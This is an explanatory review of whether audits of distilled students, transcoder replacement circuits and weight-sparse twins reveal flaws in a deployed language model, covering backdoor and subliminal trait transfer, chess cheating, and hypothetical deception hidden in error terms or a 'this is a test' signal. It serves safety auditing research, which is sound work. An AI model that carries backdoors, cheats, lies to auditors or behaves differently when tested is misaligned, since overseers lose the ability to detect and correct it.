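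What the student inherits depends on the property and the distillation method. Mansurov and colleagues compared a harmless backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests, with knowledge another teacher gained from training on benchmark questions. The backdoor hardly transferred when students trained on the teacher's text, but it could transfer when they matched the teacher's probabilities. The benchmark knowledge transferred with both methods, even when the training text was only numbers. One small Qwen student scored 56.3% on a science benchmark after training on number sequences from the benchmark-trained teacher, compared with 47.4% after training on sequences from an ordinary teacher. Gains on a second benchmark were smaller, and the ordinary teacher produced part of them too. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that broad knowledge shifts a teacher's probabilities at many positions, while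 a backdoor does not change them where the trigger is absent.

Even a backdoor that passes to the student may behave differently there. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that made a model refuse when the prompt contained a rare two-letter string. This trigger appeared in 5% of the distillation prompts. The paper measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average rate with six other rare strings. One group of Qwen teachers, which had learned the trigger at the end of the instruction, refused 99.5% of the time with the trigger and 99.0% with the other strings, a selectivity of almost zero. Their students refused 95.0% and 43.7% of the time, a selectivity of 0.51. When the trigger had instead appeared at random places in the instruction, all nine students, across three model families, were less selective than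 their teachers.

Testing the trigger in only one position can also mislead an auditor. Three Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the instruction also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% of those prompts, but 85–88% of prompts with the trigger at the end. An auditor who tried the trigger only in the middle would have thought that the students were nearly safe and inferred that the teachers were too. When Sumit and colleagues left the trigger out of the distillation prompts, selectivity fell to within 0.004 of zero in every family, in line with De Muri and colleagues' results.

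### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, without the instructions, on the remaining answers. In some cases, this student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

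Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument considers a teacher that got its trait from a small change in weights, Δ. For small changes, the effect on the teacher's outputs for the number prompts is roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix of slopes. A student with the same starting weights takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This step changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and Δ is

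Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which is never negative. If the student moves at all, it moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, even though the prompts are about numbers. For a student with different starting weights, the step need not have any relation to Δ.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the signal to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Vectors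 from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's text, which would explain why the effect is usually weak between different models.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer when all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, were trained. It also reports transfer between models with different starting weights, though this was usually much weaker. For each pair in the table, Tang, Anand and Paulo counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

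| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability for those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
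| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These students trained on numbers, but when students trained to match the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A shared starting point therefore helps a lot in the number experiments, but it is not strictly necessary for a preference to pass.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that traits more worrying to an auditor than a fondness for bears can pass in the same way, using teachers and students from the same base model. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students trained only on number sequences, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teachers' rate on prompts with female names was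 95.5%. Students of another teacher, which cheated at a computer chess game, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A letter-counting skill also passed to a student with the same base, but not to one with a different base.

The French backdoor transferred without its trigger in the data. The six backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested mostly did not transfer this way, although those teachers and students were also all Llama 2 models. Dubiński and colleagues chose settings that strengthen transfer, and they say they do not know why it is strong in some cases and weak in others.

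### Missed flaws and false alarms

An auditor who examines a student in place of its teacher can miss a flaw that the teacher has, or find one that the teacher lacks. Missed flaws are hard to allow for because the miss rate has ranged from almost 0% to almost 100% across the flaws and training methods researchers have tried. The rate for one implanted flaw is therefore a poor guide to the rate for an unknown one.

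False alarms can come from the student's own starting weights. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the teacher was the oracle, which had never seen Korean, but the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. An auditor of that student would have found a latent skill that the teacher did not have. Compression can also add errors, such as DistilGPT-2's preference for the wrong name.

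A backdoor can also come from the training data. Sumit and colleagues trained some students on the same prompts but with no teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal wherever the trigger appeared. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from these 150 poisoned examples almost as well as the distilled students had, at least when the trigger came at the end of the instruction. Finding a backdoor in a student therefore doesn't prove that the teacher had one, because someone may have tampered with the data.

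Finally, a real trait in the teacher may appear in the student as a different trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) documents this for preferences among 30 colours, where a teacher's preference for one colour could lead the student to prefer another, often a similar one. An auditor who examined such a student would correctly infer that the teacher has an unusual preference but would misidentify the colour.

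A positive finding in a student is still a useful lead. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that students disclosed hidden traits more often than their teachers did, though the effect was much weaker when the two did not share a base model. Students of a harmless teacher rarely gave false alarms. The auditor may not need to know in advance what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recovered animal preferences from the changes in students' weights alone, by looking for what stayed constant across different datasets from the same teacher.

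To follow up a lead, an auditor can first train a control student on the same prompts without the teacher, as Sumit and colleagues advise. If the control also has the flaw, the data may be the cause. The auditor should then try the suspicious prompts on the deployed model, with any trigger in several positions. If the behaviour appears, the auditor no longer needs the transfer premise. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the deployed model may need a slightly different prompt or may never have had the flaw.

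## Do replacement circuits describe the original network?

A replacement model is more closely tied to the original than a distilled copy is, because researchers train its parts to reproduce what individual layers of the original compute. But the circuit they trace through those parts is only a hypothesis about how the original reached its answer, so they need to test it on the original.

### From neurons to features

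Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, because several concepts may share each one. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the concepts again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give its standard form. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, and then turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*, written *ĥ*:

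*z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *U* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are fixed lists of numbers, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training rewards a close match between *ĥ* and *h* and penalises having many entries of *z* above zero. Researchers call the entries of *z* "features" and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which might all mention Texas.

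A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the network computes with them. Each layer of a large language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each position. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take in an MLP's input and predict its output. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of one active feature on a later one is easy to calculate. Leaving attention aside, it is the first feature's activation times a number that is the same for every prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that this number is a property of the transcoder. It describes the original network only as well as the transcoder approximates the MLP, and the calculation doesn't bound the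 error.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that the AI company Anthropic used on its own models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let *x*(ℓ) be the activations at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) the true output of its MLP. The features are

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

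where *E*(ℓ) is a matrix of weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed output of the MLP is

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

where *D*(1→ℓ) holds the weights with which first-layer features contribute to layer ℓ, and so on. Training reduces the squared distance between *ŷ*(ℓ) and *y*(ℓ), summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features.

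The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Running alone, or corrected on one prompt

To make a full replacement model, researchers replace every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and leave the attention layers unchanged. The model then runs without any correction from the original. Each layer receives the slightly wrong activations that earlier layers produced, so errors can build up.

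Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest full replacement of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models manage stored facts about a user, reports a much higher figure, 98.7%. But that study used Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, and traced its circuits with the original's attention patterns held fixed. The two percentages therefore do not show progress on the same test.

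High agreement also did not guarantee an informative circuit. Mao and colleagues traced circuits for three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with stored facts, and answering questions from them. For extracting and answering, switching off the circuit's ten main features had no detectably larger effect on Qwen-3 0.6B than switching off ten random features from the same layers. Only the circuit for deciding what to do with stored facts passed this test. The other two computations may be spread over many features or depend on attention, which the circuits do not explain.

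Because the full replacement model is often wrong, most circuit tracing uses a local replacement model, which researchers build for a single prompt:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the factors it uses to rescale activations.
2. Fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, calculate the error term *e* = *y* − *ŷ*, which is the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.
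4. Add *e* back to the transcoder's output.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But this match is not evidence that the features are right, because *ŷ* + *e* = *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y* whatever *ŷ* is. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the entire computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

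Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node pushes another up or down. Since a graph can have millions of arrows, a program keeps only the most influential ones, and people group related features by hand. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through features alone, and the other 39% passed through error nodes.

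A better test of faithfulness is to make the same change in both models and see whether the effects match. Ameisen and colleagues found that, one layer after a change, the directions of the effects in the local model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size. An auditor who picked the transcoder whose outputs best matched the original's could therefore get a less faithful one.

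### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

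The attribution graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". So far this was only a finding about the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activations of these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

| Change made in the original model | Result |
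|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken, while "Texas" features stay about the same |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The prompt still contained "Dallas" when the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer must have depended on something that represented the state. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this result on its own.

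This check is useful to an auditor because the answer comes from the original network. If the Texas step existed only in the transcoder, we would have little reason to expect the swap to make the original network answer with the capital of California. The swap is therefore good evidence for the presence claim that, on this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state.

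Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers held activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The tests were also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together and reported the layer where the change had the largest effect, although in principle a graph predicts the effect of changing any single feature at any layer.

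An arithmetic example shows how predictions can be roughly right but wrong in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which would make sense if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support separate paths for the last digit and the size, but they don't establish exactly how either one works.

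These examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An audit based on this method could explain some answers reasonably well but leave most unexplained.

### Is a matching output enough?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) question how much a replacement model can reveal about the original network. The paper is mainly about a newer method that turns activations into English, but it begins by comparing a replacement model to a species that biologists study because it is easier to work with than the one they care about. The conclusions depend on a similarity between the two that, Šekrst and Geld say, people often question and seldom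 test.

Their main objection is that a replacement circuit can match the original network's outputs even if the circuit's readable parts correspond to nothing in that network, so matching outputs can't show that the two use the same mechanism.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the 50% or 98.7% figure as evidence that a circuit is real. It is less fair to transcoder training, which compares the reconstruction with the original at every layer, not only at the end. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses sorting programs to explain why this matters. Many different programs can sort a list, but two that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably running the same algorithm.

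The other reply is the Sacramento experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept it as the best available standard, because the explanation made a prediction that could have failed in the original model. They say it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. They also argue that such checks take too much human work to cover a model that people use billions of times a day. That seems right, and it matters more for an absence claim than for a claim about one prompt. A successful intervention can confirm a mechanism already proposed, but it gives no information about mechanisms that never appeared in the graph.

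### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Olah's own toy example, from an informal note published by Anthropic, shows that matching a layer's outputs closely is not always enough. The original is a tiny network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It treats each number separately, using two neurons:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned to do almost exactly this. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. Even when this input made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised it and produced the whole answer at once.

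The original network doesn't treat that input specially. The transcoder memorises it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Suppose the memorised feature adds ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If the first number changes to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An auditor who read the transcoder would wrongly report that the original had memorised an example.

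In this example, Olah largely removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real network, because superposition adds many small slopes that do not correspond to a mechanism of interest.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the original network does take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small network whose correct circuit is known. The network has four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder reproduced the outputs using only features in the first layer,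 as if the network went straight from the inputs to the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Letting an already active early feature contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty, while using another feature to represent an intermediate step adds more. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case in their 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they used a separate transcoder for each layer and found a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated steps, so its graph did not show this interaction. They could not be sure that the interaction was present in the original model.

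A bias towards shortcuts does little to undermine the Dallas result, because it would tend to remove the Texas step rather than invent it. The bias is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model took an undisclosed intermediate step, such as considering, before it answered, whether it was being tested. The transcoder may reproduce the answer but leave that step out.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so nobody can tell from a good reconstruction score whether an autoencoder has found nearly all of them or almost none. Shi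 and colleagues also report that when training aimed only to preserve the network's final outputs, both the features and the routes the computation took varied with the random starting point.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well simplified models match the original on unfamiliar inputs. The originals were small networks that had learned to close brackets correctly, from training examples with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep.

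The researchers simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent bracket that is still open, by reducing the lists of numbers it uses for matching positions to their four most important dimensions. On sequences whose patterns of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

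A different simplification gave the opposite error. It made the network attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. An auditor relying on the simplified version could have overestimated the original's reliability.

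Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to complete Java code when they tested the networks on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that required a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, than for those with many clues in the nearby text. In a safety audit, underestimating an ability would be the worse error if the ability were dangerous, while overestimating reliability would be worse if people depended on the model. The direction of the error depended on the simplification, so an auditor could not correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

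These networks were far smaller than any commercial model, and their simplifications were cruder than a transcoder. But a transcoder failed more obviously on an unusual prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal just before the answer, but nobody could trace what had activated them. The local replacement model still matched the original exactly, because its error terms supplied what the transcoder had missed.

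### Deception and the error term

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a replacement model cannot conclude that the original is safe, because the original may compute the same outputs differently. Researchers can report only that they did not find such a mechanism in the replacement.

Suppose a deployed model falsely tells an auditor that it followed its instructions. The auditor builds a local replacement model for that prompt, and it gives the same false answer. If the transcoder has no features for the computation that led to this answer, that computation goes into the error terms. The graph may then show an error node contributing to the answer, with nothing leading into the node. The auditor can tell that something unexplained affected the answer, but not what it represented or which part of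 the prompt produced it.

The error terms can't be ignored. Removing some of them severely disrupted a small language model that Shi and colleagues discuss, so even the readable circuit depended on the unexplained part.

Small errors can also matter. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers split a model's representations of concepts into two components, one of which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When they replaced this component with the corresponding one from a different concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced the much larger component instead, this happened in only 5% of trials. The experiment did not test transcoder errors, but it shows why an auditor cannot judge the importance of an error term by its size.

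Larger dictionaries of features would reduce the error, though perhaps not to zero. Shi and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would leave 18.6% of the variation unexplained however many features were available. This may not hold for other methods. They also report that larger dictionaries tend to have trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones. If deception is rare in the transcoder's training text, adding features might help least in deceptive contexts, where the auditor most needs the error to be small.

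An attribution graph can omit computations that its error terms do not capture. It takes the original network's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "1945" from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it had identified that option. The graph also leaves out inactive features. If a model gave a dishonest answer because something had suppressed a feature that normally leads it to admit a mistake, the suppressed feature would not appear unless the auditor already knew to add it.

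Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that will end with it. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs could not show which. Similarly, an auditor who finds no feature for a planned deception can't tell whether the model planned none or the transcoder has no feature for it.

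For each prompt, an auditor can still report how much of the influence on the answer runs through error nodes, and treat a prompt with a high share as largely uninspected. The original network's activations also include what the features fail to reconstruct, so a probe on those activations could detect a signal that the features miss. Both checks require access to the deployed model. So does building a local replacement model, because its error terms come from running the original.

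Barez and colleagues suggest making tests like the Texas–California swap systematic. In an interchange intervention, researchers apply activation patching to the original network, make the corresponding change in the replacement, and check whether both models change their answers in the same way. They can also train the replacement to pass such tests. This would give an auditor much better evidence that a circuit they have found is real. To rule out a circuit they have not found, the auditor would also need a limit on how much the two computations can differ for a given reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues list this as future research.

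## Could a readable twin be audited, or deployed instead?

Researchers who use distilled copies or replacement models study those models while the unreadable network stays in service. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should instead replace the unreadable network with a model that people can read.

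### Rudin's argument

Rudin objects to building a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the simpler model computed exactly what the black box does, it would be a readable version of the black box, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong about what the black box does on some inputs. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong on the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which inputs those are.

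Two models can also agree on nearly every output and still work differently. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to it, found that race mattered in the linear model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica had assumed that what was true of the linear model was also true of COMPAS, which may be false.

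Rudin's alternative is a three-rule model that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

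If a court ran these three rules, an auditor who read them would have read the deployed model, and would not have to defend the premise that findings about a twin transfer to it. The rules might still be bad. They predict arrest for every male defendant aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, but anybody who reads them can see that and object to it.

### Is a simplified explanation good enough?

Rudin is right that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, but it can still be right about the point at issue. The Texas–California swap confirmed one step in how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question, even though the transcoder used for it was far from exact. Rudin's argument is strongest against claims that something is absent, because an error in an unknown place could hide what the auditor is looking for.

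*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientists' idealised models, which are strictly false but still help people understand the world. It adds that a readable model also simplifies whatever it makes predictions about. That is true but doesn't help an auditor much, because Rudin's three rules state exactly what the three-rule model does, even if their predictions about who will be arrested are wrong.

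There is also a practical objection. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can go back and make an existing system readable by design, so people who must examine one still need some way to explain it. The explanations may lose little. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations of a black box and finds only a small gap between the predictor and the black box on its datasets, though it grants that such a score does not settle whether a model can be audited.

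For language models, the main obstacle is capability. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but the evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain more generally that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features, so a developer can pick a readable one.

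Language models work on raw text, and no readable model performs nearly as well as the best of them. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. That ban would not currently stop anyone from deploying a frontier language model.

### A language model with most of its weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make small language models readable by removing most of their connections. They trained transformer language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which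 made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while every other part of the network was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with a similar loss on the training data.

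The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the signal selects the matching closing mark.

Reading a circuit can expose a flaw. One readable model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Such a prediction is useful to an auditor because it comes from a readable model but anyone can test it on the deployed one.

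Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. A year later, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to keep a model readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

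Even the small models are only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method found a meaning for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

### Bridges between a sparse twin and a dense model

Since a sparse model is too slow to replace a dense one, Gao and colleagues also tried linking the two. They took a dense model that they had already trained and trained a sparse twin alongside it. Before each attention block and each MLP block, they placed a "bridge" with two parts:

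- The encoder *f* converts the dense model's activations *d* into a prediction of the twin's activations *s*. It multiplies them by a matrix and keeps only the largest values.
- The decoder *g* converts *s* back into a prediction of *d*, using a matrix alone.

Training adjusts the twin and the bridges to do four things at once:

1. The twin predicts the next token well by itself.
2. At every bridge *i*, *f_i*(*d_i*) is close to *s_i*, and *g_i*(*s_i*) is close to *d_i*.
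3. In one kind of hybrid run, the dense model processes the text as far as bridge *i*, the encoder converts its activations, and the twin finishes the calculation. The final probabilities match the dense model's own.
4. In the other kind, the twin starts, the decoder converts, and the dense model finishes. The final probabilities again match the dense model's own.

As in distillation, mismatch in the hybrid runs is measured by KL divergence. But a distilled student only has to match its teacher's outputs, whereas each part of the twin has to work with activations from the other network. Training still covers only a small fraction of the possible hybrids. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose each block from one network or the other, but each hybrid run in training switches networks only once.

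Gao and colleagues then used the bridges to carry a change from the twin to the dense model. They chose a node in the twin by hand and recorded its activation *a* on a prompt and *a′* on a contrasting prompt. They changed the dense model's activations by

Δ*d* = λ(*a′* − *a*)*w*

where *w* is the node's row of weights in the decoder, suitably rescaled, and λ sets the strength of the change from 0 to 1.

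In the first experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers moved the twin's node for quotation mark type towards its value for a single quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second experiment, the prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers moved a node towards its value for "while True", which needs a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

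These results are good evidence for the narrow presence claim that the dense model's activations contain a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, which the twin helped researchers find. They do not show that the dense model works out the type of mark by the same steps as the twin. The weaker second result may mean that the dense model also keeps the relevant information somewhere else. The evidence also covers only two hand-picked nodes, in two twins of one four-layer model.

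Other work gives reason to doubt that sparse and dense networks divide up a computation in the same way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in GPT-2 sparse and found that the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40–50%. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built a small model of children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time, then distilled its readable MLP into a dense one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the readable ones. A bridge can handle some mixing, because its matrices combine many neurons, but it can't make two networks compute an answer in the same way.

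### A twin for deception only

Training a sparse twin of an entire frontier model would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training one only on a narrow but important set of prompts, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think such a twin could be valuable for safety cases even if it did not fully explain the model.

To support a claim about deception, a twin would have to match the deployed model's answers on the chosen prompts, and hybrid runs would have to work at every bridge, preferably with several switches. Changes to the twin's nodes would need to have the predicted effects in the deployed model, including changes to nodes that weren't selected for looking promising. The auditor would also have to show that whatever the encoder discards is harmless. If the deployed model has a signal for "this is a test" and the twin has no equivalent,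 the signal may be lost at the bridge, much as a transcoder can leave such a signal in its error term.

Deception also probably needs a much larger circuit than quotation marks do. To lie well, a model has to represent what is true, what the other person believes and what it would gain if they believed something else. In a comment on leogao's forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

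Choosing the prompts may be harder still. Refusal seems the most promising of the three topics, because harmful requests are easy to collect and refusals are easy to recognise. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would need prompts on which the model pursues it, but anyone who had them would already have found the objective. A twin trained without them might never learn the computation behind the objective.

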